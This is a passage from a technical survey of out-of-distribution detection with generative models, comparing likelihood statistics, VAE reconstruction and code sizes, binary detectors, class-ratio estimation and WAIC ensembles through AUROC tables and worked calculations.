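| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.848 | 0.980 | 0.832 | 0.976 |
| Traffic signs | 0.611 | 0.948 | 0.503 | 0.661 |
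| CIFAR-10 | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet | 0.537 | 0.634 | 0.535 | 0.501 |

The method works best on datasets that contain one kind of image, such as faces. On ImageNet, the most varied dataset, Glow's AUROC against CelebA was only 0.300, meaning that the detector usually gave the faces lower anomaly scores than ImageNet's own test images. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector trained on such varied photographs should reject other photographs at all, since there is no meaningful boundary between the subjects of CIFAR-10 and those of ImageNet.

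For the diffusion model, computing the full likelihood bound and its gradient would take about a minute per image. The detector therefore uses only the term for the last denoising step, which needs one pass through the network. Detection gradually got worse with terms for higher noise levels.

They also combined the layers with Fisher's method, using two-sided p-values. For Glow and single images, Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.852 for the Gaussian densities. Almost half of this difference comes from one pair, ImageNet against traffic signs, where Fisher's method had an AUROC of 0.448 and the densities 0.997. On most pairs the densities were only slightly better.

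In a smaller experiment on FashionMNIST, Dauncey and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM to the gradient norms. Against MNIST, the SVM reached 0.979 with PixelCNN but 0.819 with Glow. Serrà and colleagues reported 0.967 with PixelCNN++ and 0.998 with Glow for the likelihood corrected by file size.

### Reconstruction error and code size in a VAE

*Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) proposes a principle for choosing which statistics of a VAE to give a detector. The encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code into a Gaussian distribution over images. The mean and standard deviation fully determine a Gaussian, so a detector should use them instead of the likelihood that the VAE computes from them.

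They reduce the means and standard deviations to three numbers:

- the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖, where x̂ is the decoder's output for the image's mean code;
- the size of the mean code, ‖μ(x)‖;
- the size of its standard deviation, ‖σ(x)‖.

Two pieces of evidence can cancel in the likelihood, as in the CelebA example. If an outlier has familiar textures but unfamiliar content, the decoder may reconstruct it well while its code looks unusual.

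Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, either the code or the reconstruction must give an outlier away. The core of the proof is the triangle inequality. Suppose the outlier is at least m away from every in-distribution image, the VAE reconstructs in-distribution images to within r, and moving a code by a distance d moves the decoder's output by at most Ld. If the outlier's code is within d of some in-distribution code, then its reconstruction error is at least

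m − r − Ld.

With m = 10, r = 1, L = 2 and d = 1, the error is at least 7, while in-distribution images have errors of at most 1. If d is large, the outlier's code is far from the in-distribution codes. An outlier can escape both checks only if L is large, meaning that the decoder produces very different images from neighbouring codes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that constants such as L are hard to measure, so the theorem explains when the method should work but doesn't guarantee that it will work for a particular VAE.

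The detector also uses the norm of a code instead of its distance to in-distribution codes. Huang and colleagues observed that in-distribution codes lie close to a sphere, and they changed the training objective to strengthen this tendency. The replacement works if these codes cover the whole sphere. If part of the sphere is empty, the detector misses outliers whose codes lie there, because their norms are typical.

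They tried two methods of combining the three statistics. COPOD adds up the negative logarithms of each statistic's tail probabilities, much as Fisher's method does. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the three statistics are from their in-distribution average.

They also tried using two VAEs. They took the reconstruction error from one with a code of only one or two dimensions, which makes outliers harder to reconstruct. The other two statistics came from one with a code of about 1,000 dimensions, which leaves more room to separate the codes of outliers from those of normal data.

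| Training data | Outliers | VAE bound | DoSE, as published | One VAE, COPOD | One VAE, Mahalanobis | Two VAEs, COPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside down | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
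| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One small VAE with COPOD matches or slightly beats DoSE on every row. The figures for DoSE come from other models, including Glow for the colour images, so the small differences are weak evidence about which method is better. Using two VAEs raised the AUROC on upside-down photographs but lowered it on three other rows.

The results conflict with one of Dauncey and colleagues' conclusions. Their VAE produced poor samples and detected out-of-distribution data poorly, which they took as a sign that detection depends mainly on how well the model captures the data. Huang and colleagues' VAE also estimates likelihoods poorly, but it separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, so a weak model can evidently support a good detector if the statistics suit the model.

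### Correlated statistics

Like Fisher's method, adding log-densities counts repeated evidence more than once. Suppose a detector adds the squared z-values of its statistics, and one statistic appears twice. If the duplicated statistic deviates by 2.2 standard deviations, it contributes 2 × 2.2² = 9.7 to the sum, more than the 9 from another statistic that deviates by 3. DoSE's VAE statistics have this problem because any two of the rate, the entropy and the cross-entropy determine the third.

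Fitting a separate density to each statistic can also miss unusual combinations. If two statistics have a correlation of 0.9, z-values of 2 and 2 are fairly ordinary together, but 2 and −2 are extremely unlikely. The sum of squares ignores the correlation and is 8 for both pairs. The squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for it and is 4.2 for the first pair and 80 for the second.

The correlations between a handful of statistics are easy to estimate, so the detector can be fitted to them jointly. With 1,353 layers, the covariance matrix has about 916,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a small held-out set, so Dauncey and colleagues treat the layers as independent. They found that neighbouring layers were strongly correlated, but that the correlation fell quickly with distance.

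### Bandwidth

Bergamin and colleagues point out that a density estimate requires choosing an extra setting. In the example with training values of 8 to 12, a bandwidth of 10 gives densities of 0.039 at 10 and 0.035 at 15, so the outlying value looks almost ordinary. A bandwidth of 0.1 gives 0.80 at 10 but only 0.000006 at 10.5, even though 10.5 lies between two training values.

The problem is milder with thousands of training values, because the gaps between them are small. Morningstar and colleagues used SciPy's default, which calculates the bandwidth from the number of values and their spread. Another common approach is to choose the bandwidth that gives held-out data the highest average log-density.

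Beyond the range of the training values, the log-density falls with the square of the distance measured in bandwidths. At 50 bandwidths away, it is lower by about 1,250, enough to outweigh every other statistic. Double-precision arithmetic rounds densities this small to zero, which gives all distant outliers the same detection score of minus infinity. Computing the log-density directly avoids this.

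### Too many statistics

Huang and colleagues warn that adding too many statistics can severely impair the detector, because simple density estimators work less well in higher dimensions, but Morningstar and colleagues conclude that there may be little need to choose them carefully.

An experiment on FashionMNIST against MNIST supports the relaxed view. Morningstar and colleagues added statistics that were random noise, with the same distribution for both datasets. Adding 10,000 of them lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01. They also tried a worst case, in which the added statistics always made outliers look perfectly typical. About 100 of these noticeably weakened the version with separate densities, and about 20 did the same to the SVM.

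This tolerance probably depends on how easy that pair of datasets is. DoSE's AUROC on it was 0.998, and outliers far out in the tails can have log-densities hundreds lower than ordinary images, so the score can tolerate a lot of noise. If three independent Gaussian statistics gave an AUROC of 0.95, and the detection score were roughly normal with the same variance for inliers and outliers, adding 100 useless statistics would lower the AUROC to about 0.61. A short list of statistics is therefore safer when outliers are hard to detect.

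### Memorised training data

DoSE fits its detector to the generative model's own training images, so it can wrongly flag new in-distribution images, as can tests that compute p-values from training images. Suppose memorisation raises the log-likelihood of training images two standard deviations above that of new in-distribution images. A detector that flags the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of training values would then flag about half of new in-distribution images.

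Setting the threshold on held-out images restores the intended false alarm rate, but the detector still treats the training images' values as the most normal. An outlier with an unusually high likelihood, such as a picture of a house number, could look more normal than a new photograph.

Morningstar and colleagues compare the detection scores of training and held-out images before using the detector. They measure the difference with the expected calibration error, which is near zero when held-out images receive the same range of scores as training images. Without countermeasures, both Glow and the VAEs memorised their training data to an extreme degree.

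A penalty on large weights was enough to limit the problem for Glow. For the VAEs, they started training with a weight of 100 on the rate and halved it every three epochs, which kept the codes close to the prior early on. The calibration error then fell to about 1% for most models.

A simpler precaution is to fit the detector to images held out from the generative model's training, as Dauncey and colleagues do. This leaves slightly less data for training the generative model, and the threshold should be set on a separate batch of images used to fit neither the model nor the detector.

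## Training a binary detector with example outliers

A one-class detector treats every rare combination of statistics as a sign of an outlier, because its training data contains no outliers. A binary detector also trains on example outliers, so it can learn which statistics separate them from in-distribution inputs and how much weight to give each.

The simplest binary detector is a logistic regression. From the statistics t₁, …, tₖ it computes

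log [P(outlier) / P(in-distribution)] = b + w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ.

The procedure is:

1. Compute the same statistics on held-out in-distribution inputs and on the example outliers.
2. Rescale each statistic to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the in-distribution inputs.
3. Fit b and the weights so that they make the known labels as probable as possible.
4. Use the left-hand side, the log-odds, as the detection score.

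As with a one-class detector, the in-distribution inputs must be held out, because the regression could otherwise learn to recognise memorised images.

Logistic regression handles repeated statistics better than adding log-densities does. If one statistic appears twice, the fit can split a single weight between the copies instead of counting the same evidence twice. A small neural network can replace the regression when the boundary between inliers and outliers is curved.

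*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known early version. At each layer of an image classifier, the method finds the nearest class average by Mahalanobis distance, adjusts the image slightly to bring it closer to that average, and measures the distance again. A logistic regression weights the distances from the different layers. *Unity is strength* (2021) fits the same kind of regression to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Both use features from a classifier trained on class labels, not likelihoods.

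### What the detector estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that an ideal binary detector ranks inputs by a ratio of two densities. If a share π of the training examples is in-distribution, Bayes' rule gives

P(in-distribution | x) / P(outlier | x) = [p_in(x) / p_out(x)] · [π / (1 − π)].

Here p_out is the density of the training outliers. When the detector takes statistics as input instead of the image, both densities are over those statistics.

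The proportion of outliers in the training set changes only the constant π/(1 − π), so it affects the predicted probabilities but not the ranking or the AUROC. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of outliers and inliers gives an input 9 to 1 odds of being an outlier. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier in practice, the correct odds are 9/999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

The ratio gives little information about outliers unlike those used in training. An input with a density of 10⁻⁹ under the in-distribution source and 10⁻¹² under the training outliers is very rare under both, but the ratio favours in-distribution by 1,000 to 1. In regions where neither group has any training examples, the output depends on how the regression or network extrapolates.

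If the outliers are uniform over all possible images, p_out is constant and the ratio ranks inputs by p_in alone, so the plain likelihood is a special case of the ratio. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) also shows that likelihood is the optimal detector for uniformly distributed outliers. But almost every image drawn uniformly is noise, so optimality against such outliers does little to help detect images of house numbers.

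### Catching simple images and passing noise

A detector might use two statistics, the log-likelihood L and the complexity C, which is measured by compressed file size. Both are expressed in standard deviations from the average in-distribution photograph. Simple images tend to have high likelihoods, so we assume a correlation of −0.5 between L and C. The example outliers are images of house numbers, which average L = 2 and C = −2 and have the same spread as the photographs.

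If both groups are Gaussian and equally large, the ideal log-odds of being an outlier are

(4/3)(L − C − 2).

The detector gives the average photograph a score of −2.7, which corresponds to a 6% probability of being an outlier, and the average house number a score of 2.7, or 94%. The AUROC on house numbers is 0.95. A one-class detector based on the Mahalanobis distance would reach only 0.87, because it also counts deviations in directions unrelated to house numbers.

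A noisy image with L = −6 and C = 4 has log-odds of (4/3)(−12) = −16, which is a probability of about one in nine million of being an outlier. The detector therefore rates it as far more normal than the average photograph, although its likelihood is six standard deviations too low. If such images have the same spread as the photographs, the AUROC on them is close to 0. The plain likelihood threshold and the one-class detector would both catch nearly all of them.

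Even with noisy images added to the training outliers, a logistic regression on L and C fails because house numbers and noise lie on opposite sides of the photographs, and a straight line cannot separate the photographs from both. Adding L², C² and LC as inputs, or replacing the regression with a small network, allows a boundary that curves around the photographs, but the detector has still been trained on only two kinds of outlier.

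### Where the example outliers come from

The choice of training outliers can matter more than the method that uses them. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several methods that train on the same outliers. With thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution images, the main variants missed between 18.4% and 19.6% of test outliers on average. Changing the training outliers had far larger effects.

The table gives AUROCs for binary detectors with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The detectors take images as input, not statistics from a generative model. The LSUN images here are photographs of classrooms, and OpenImages and 80 Million Tiny Images are large, varied photograph collections.

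| Training outliers | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA | Uniform noise | Smooth noise | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.712 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 1.000 | 0.471 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of pixels changed | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.485 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.373 | 0.651 | 0.386 | 0.989 | 0.552 |
| OpenImages | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.683 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

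The detectors in the last three rows share a network with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which tends to help detection, so the comparison between rows is not perfectly controlled.

Training on real outliers works best when future outliers will resemble past ones. Choi and colleagues tested this approach on credit card fraud, using a test set of 492 fraudulent and 492 normal transactions. Their binary classifier took the raw transaction features as input and had two hidden layers of 512 units. They trained it on known fraud and normal transactions, weighting each fraudulent example 580 times as heavily as a normal one. They trained the generative models only on normal transactions.

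| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on known fraud | 0.991 | 4.0% |
| One VAE | 0.946 | 15.7% |
| Ensemble of VAEs (WAIC) | 0.947 | 15.2% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the classifier's lead to the test frauds coming from the same distribution as the training frauds. The classifier could fall behind on a new type of fraud, but they did not test one. Its figure may also be too high. The public dataset contains only 492 frauds, so if the test set is as stated, it probably includes frauds the classifier was trained on.

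A detector trained on real example outliers can fail on other kinds of outliers. One trained with SVHN's house numbers as the outliers separated them from photographs perfectly, but did worse than chance on classrooms and uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the training task, which the network can solve using features specific to house numbers.

**Corrupted training data** requires no extra data collection, but corruption is often easy to detect. Against uniform noise, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, leaving little error from which the detector could learn more about photographs. Changing 10% of the pixels gave a somewhat higher AUROC on average, but it was still close to chance on most outliers other than uniform noise. Ren and colleagues use the same corruption for their background model, and reported an AUROC of 0.931 on SVHN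 for the resulting likelihood ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues got 0.126 when they ran the published code with a PixelCNN++, so the result appears fragile.

Broad auxiliary datasets gave the best results. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a large collection of mainly natural images with varied subjects and no technical details that distinguish it from the in-distribution images. When the outliers were shrunk with a different interpolation method, the detector reached 100% training accuracy by recognising the resizing, and learned nothing that carried over to other outliers.

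Near-OOD images remain hard to detect unless the auxiliary data closely matches the training data in style. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.948 with Tiny Images as the auxiliary data but 0.683 with OpenImages. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, and few practical applications will have auxiliary data so closely related to their training data. Tiny Images has also been withdrawn by its creators because it contained offensive images.

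Class labels can make up for some of this. With OpenImages as the example outliers, combining the binary detector with the classifier's confidence raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.897, but an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence reached 0.896 without any example outliers.

**Samples from a generative model** are the fourth option. A generative adversarial network already trains a binary detector, called the discriminator, to separate real data from the generator's output. In a two-dimensional example, Choi and colleagues trained four such networks on the same Gaussian data. Each discriminator learned a different boundary, depending on where its generator's samples fell, and none of the boundaries enclosed the data. A better model, such as Glow, does not generate house numbers when trained on CIFAR-10, so a detector cannot learn to recognise them from its samples.

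### Class-ratio estimation

If the aim is a density ratio, a classifier can estimate it without any generative model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, take this approach. They write the in-distribution density as

p_in(x) ∝ p_base(x) · s(x),

where p_base covers images in general and s(x) is high for images whose content belongs to the training data. Then s(x) is proportional to p_in(x)/p_base(x). A classifier that sees equal numbers of examples from the two sources estimates this ratio as P(in | x)/P(base | x).

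They built the base set in two ways. In the first, they cropped random squares from the training images, between 16 and 30 pixels wide for colour images, and enlarged them to 32×32. This keeps local texture but disturbs the overall content. In the second, they used 300,000 photographs from Tiny Images, after removing those that belong to classes in the CIFAR, LSUN and Places datasets.

Both base sets also include the in-distribution images, so that p_base is positive wherever p_in is. Including them does not change the ideal ranking. If the ratio without these images is r and they make up half the base set, the new ratio is 2r/(1 + r), which increases with r.

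The ratio is still undefined for a test image that has zero density under the base distribution. Adding Gaussian noise to the base images solves this by making their density positive everywhere, but a classifier could then separate the two groups by noise level alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore add the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to both groups. The noise raised the AUROC and made it much more stable over the 1,000 epochs of training.

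The colour experiments used a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and the greyscale experiments used a ResNet-18. The AUROCs are averages over five runs. The last two columns give published results for a likelihood ratio between two generative models, one fitted to the training data and the other to Tiny Images.

| Training data | Outliers | Classifier, crops | Classifier, Tiny Images | Two Glows | Two PixelCNNs |
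|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 | 0.668 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.477 | 0.644 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.385 | 0.905 | – | – |
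| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.731 | 0.973 | – | – |

With Tiny Images as the base, the classifier beats both pairs of generative models on four of the six rows where all three have results. Its AUROC of 0.859 on CIFAR-100 is also far higher than that of pixel-based likelihood statistics, which usually score below 0.65 on that pair. Much of this advantage may come from the link between CIFAR and Tiny Images, since Bitterwolf and colleagues' detector did much worse on CIFAR-100 with OpenImages.

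The crops are too unpredictable to rely on. They give an AUROC of 0.370 on LSUN when the training data is CIFAR-10 and 0.950 when it is CIFAR-100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that crops do not cover the full range of images with realistic local texture.

### Likelihood statistics as classifier inputs

There is little published evidence on how well a binary classifier trained on statistics such as typicality, rate or gradient norms detects new kinds of outlier images. The closest recent evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, which treat human text as in-distribution and machine text as outliers.

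*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) uses the language model GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of each token (a word or part of a word), Sₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The paper's detector, DivEye, measures how surprisal varies across a text. The sum of the surprisals is the text's negative log-likelihood, so two four-token passages with surprisals of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2, 9, 1, 8 have the same likelihood, but their variances are 0 and 16.7.

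DivEye computes nine statistics:

- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the surprisals;
- the mean and variance of the changes from one token to the next;
- the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the changes in those changes.

Basani and Chen's detector passes its input features to XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They tested it on MAGE, a benchmark with text from many domains and language models. For comparison, the table includes a detector that uses only the entropy of the model's predictions.

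| Test | DivEye | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and generators | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Text from an unseen generator, BLOOM-7B | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Stories, after training on stories | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Stories, after training on other domains | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The unseen generator is the closest equivalent to an unfamiliar kind of outlier, and DivEye's AUROC is only slightly lower on it than on familiar generators. This is encouraging for combining likelihood statistics, but the test is milder than those on images because language models resemble one another far more than house numbers resemble random noise. DivEye's error rates are also high. On BLOOM-7B, it flagged 25% of human texts and missed 23% of machine texts, even though Basani and Chen chose the most favourable threshold for each method.

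Other text detectors use similar information. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) sorts surprisals into a few levels, counts the transitions between them, and compares these counts with those from human and machine reference texts. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) replicates a system that combines token probabilities and entropies with grammatical features and a fine-tuned language model, so it is hard to isolate the contribution of the likelihood statistics.

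Researchers in this field do not yet routinely test detectors on new data. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trains detectors on one dataset and tests them on another, but its classical detectors use linguistic statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that several studies selected features within one type of text without checking whether those features transferred to other types.

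Text detectors can also learn shortcuts, as image detectors can learn to recognise resizing. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) separated human from machine text with AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.997 on three sets of scientific writing, using only the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes. A high AUROC on familiar data may therefore reflect how the files were prepared.

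### Tuning on the test outliers

A binary detector's AUROC is misleading if the outliers used to test it also influenced its weights or settings. The most obvious case is training and testing on the same images, but choosing settings by their test AUROC also inflates the result. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and their measured values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured value will be about 0.637 on average.

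Splitting one outlier dataset into a tuning half and a test half removes this error but leaves a larger one, because the detector is still tested on the kind of outlier it was fitted to. In the example with two statistics, fitting on half of the house numbers and testing on the other half gives an AUROC of 0.95, but this test doesn't reveal that the detector will accept noisy images as in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues' detector, trained with SVHN images as example outliers, had an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN test images but 0.386 on uniform noise.

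Estimating performance on unfamiliar outliers requires excluding entire sources from the fitting. With four sources, one can fit the weights on two, choose the settings on the third and test on the fourth, then rotate the roles. Closely related sources should stay in the same group, because CIFAR-100, for example, is not a wholly new source for a detector trained on Tiny Images.

The same rule applies to methods with only a few adjustable weights. To compare Lee and colleagues' detector with others, Bitterwolf and colleagues refitted its layer weights and the size of its image adjustment on OpenImages, and left that dataset out of the average test results. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Lee and colleagues' detector scored 0.963 on SVHN, 0.868 on CIFAR-100 and 0.767 on CelebA.

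## Ensembling generative models

Unlike a binary detector, an ensemble doesn't need example outliers. It consists of several generative models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes all of them towards similar likelihoods for inputs like the training data, but does little to constrain their likelihoods for other inputs. The models should therefore assign similar likelihoods to in-distribution inputs and more varied likelihoods to outliers, much as curves fitted through the same points stay close together near the points and spread apart beyond them.

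The detector has to measure how much the models disagree, because averaging their likelihoods is not enough. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights and averaged their likelihoods. SVHN images still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, by almost the same margin as with one model.

### WAIC step by step

Choi and colleagues combine the average with a penalty for disagreement. Their detection score is the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion,

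WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)].

The statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced the criterion to correct for the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. In theory, the mean and variance run over the posterior, the distribution of parameter settings that remain plausible after seeing the training data. Choi and colleagues could not sample from the exact posterior of a deep model, so they used independently trained models instead:

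1. Train five models with the same architecture on the full training set, each from different initial weights.
2. Compute the new input's log-likelihood under each model.
3. Subtract the variance of the five values from their mean.
4. Flag the input if the result is below a threshold chosen on held-out data.

Suppose the five models give one input log-likelihoods of −98, −99, −100, −101 and −102. The mean is −100 and the variance is 2, so WAIC is −102. They give a second input −75, −80, −85, −90 and −95, with a mean of −85 and a variance of 50, so WAIC is −135. The second input has a higher average log-likelihood, but its lower WAIC suggests that it is more likely to be out-of-distribution.

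Choi and colleagues used Glow for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for the greyscale datasets, and estimated each VAE's log-likelihood from 16 random codes. These are their AUROCs:

| Training data | Outliers | One model's likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mirrored | 0.501 | 0.500 |
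| CIFAR-10 | Upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.920 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | Upside down | 0.668 | 0.740 |
| MNIST | Upside down | 0.800 | 0.813 |

The result on SVHN is remarkable, since it turns an almost complete reversal into perfect detection. On flipped CIFAR-10 photographs, WAIC remains at chance.

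The gains on FashionMNIST are less impressive because a single VAE's rate did better on two of the same datasets, with AUROCs of 0.871 on MNIST and 0.832 on Omniglot. In early experiments, both the likelihood and WAIC performed poorly on every source of outliers for FashionMNIST. Choi and colleagues fixed this by reducing the weight on the rate during training to 0.1, which made the VAEs reconstruct images more faithfully. They did so after seeing the results on outliers, so the FashionMNIST figures may be somewhat optimistic.

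### Inputs altered to raise the likelihood

Choi and colleagues also tested inputs designed to defeat a likelihood threshold. They used the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood to shift each pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0 on these inputs for MNIST and 0.001 for FashionMNIST, while WAIC had an AUROC of 1.000 on both.

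However, the rate of a single VAE also reached 1.000 on both. Choi and colleagues explain that the alteration mainly reduces the distortion, which is the larger part of the VAE's bound, so the image's code still looks unusual. Detecting this attack therefore does not require an ensemble. An attacker with access to all five models could use the gradient of WAIC itself, which is a harder test than raising the likelihood.

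### Why WAIC should not work

Choi and colleagues report an experiment that casts doubt on their own method, WAIC. They drew samples from a standard Gaussian, fitted an ensemble of ten Gaussians, each with some of the data left out, and computed WAIC at different distances from the origin. WAIC fell steadily with distance, so the origin scored as the most in-distribution point, even in high dimensions, where samples almost never land near it.

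A short calculation shows why. Suppose each model has the correct covariance but misplaces the mean by a random error with standard deviation s in each coordinate. At a point x, the models' average log-density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, and the variance is s²‖x‖² plus another constant. Therefore

WAIC(x) = constant − (½ + s²)‖x‖².

This ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does. Variance across the models is lowest at the origin, so the variance penalty does not correct the likelihood's error there.

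Glow maps images of house numbers (SVHN) closer to the origin of its latent space than it maps photographs, so Choi and colleagues expected WAIC to miss them. But they found that distance from the origin varied more across the five models for SVHN and CelebA images than for CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that a model's likelihoods for out-of-distribution images depend heavily on its initial weights and architecture.

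The Gaussian example may also be too simple to predict the behaviour of neural networks. Its models differ only by small errors in a few parameters, whereas two networks can fit the same photographs and still assign very different likelihoods to other images. This difference suggests why WAIC might work, but doesn't prove that it does. In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues object that no rigorous argument supports using WAIC to test whether data fit a model.

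### Failed replications

In the same paper, Nalisnick and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the result on SVHN. They trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and found that the WAIC values of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or were higher. Choi and colleagues had used the Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp and had stopped training early based on validation data. Neither change made a difference when Nalisnick and colleagues tried it.

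Morningstar and colleagues also trained five copies of each model and compared WAIC with the likelihood:

| Model | Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.532 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.802 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.989 | 0.831 |
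| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | Uniform noise | 0.998 | 0.878 |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | Upside down | 0.702 | 0.473 |

WAIC helped on some pairs, but its AUROC on SVHN was 0.143 instead of 1.000. Its average rank across all pairs was 3.06 (1 is best), compared with 2.2 for the plain likelihood and 2.7 for typicality. Alexander Alemi co-wrote both this paper and the original WAIC paper, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

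Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) had similar trouble in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They computed WAIC with five independently trained VAEs, and it did worse than the likelihood on all three of their benchmarks.

The results for models trained on SVHN challenge the assumption that an ensemble's models disagree more about out-of-distribution inputs than about inputs like their training data. A single Glow's likelihood ranks 99% of pairs of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but WAIC ranks only 80% correctly. Subtracting the variance can reverse a correct ranking only if the models disagree more about the house number than about the photograph. If the ensemble's mean log-likelihood ranks pairs about as well as a single model does, the models must have disagreed more about the house number in nearly a fifth of the pairs.

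### How the units change WAIC

The conflicting results may come from the unit of the log-likelihood. WAIC subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood from its mean. Dividing every log-likelihood by 10 divides the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so the variance penalty becomes a tenth as large relative to the mean.

Papers on images often report log-likelihoods in bits per dimension, while software usually computes them in nats. For a 32×32 colour image, one bit per dimension is 3,072 × ln 2 ≈ 2,129 nats. Switching from nats to bits per dimension therefore makes the penalty about 2,129 times weaker relative to the mean.

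In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment with Glow, the average log-likelihood was about 1.07 bits per dimension, or roughly 2,280 nats per image, higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. For WAIC, computed in nats, to cancel this gap, the variance across the ensemble must be at least 2,280 higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. If the variance for CIFAR-10 were zero, a standard deviation of √2,280 ≈ 48 nats on SVHN would be enough, which is 0.022 bits per dimension, or about 2% of the gap.

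Suppose the five log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 10 nats for a photograph and 60 nats for a house number:

| | Photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, nats | −7,376 | −5,087 |
| Variance, nats² | 100 | 3,600 |
| WAIC from nats | −7,476 | −8,687 |
| Mean, bits per dimension | −3.464 | −2.389 |
| Variance in those units | 0.00002 | 0.0008 |
| WAIC from bits per dimension | −3.464 | −2.390 |

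In nats, the house number is clearly more suspicious than the photograph. In bits per dimension, the photograph looks more suspicious for the same models and images, because the penalty almost vanishes. To cancel the lead in these units, the models' standard deviation on SVHN would have to exceed 1 bit per dimension, about 46 times its actual value.

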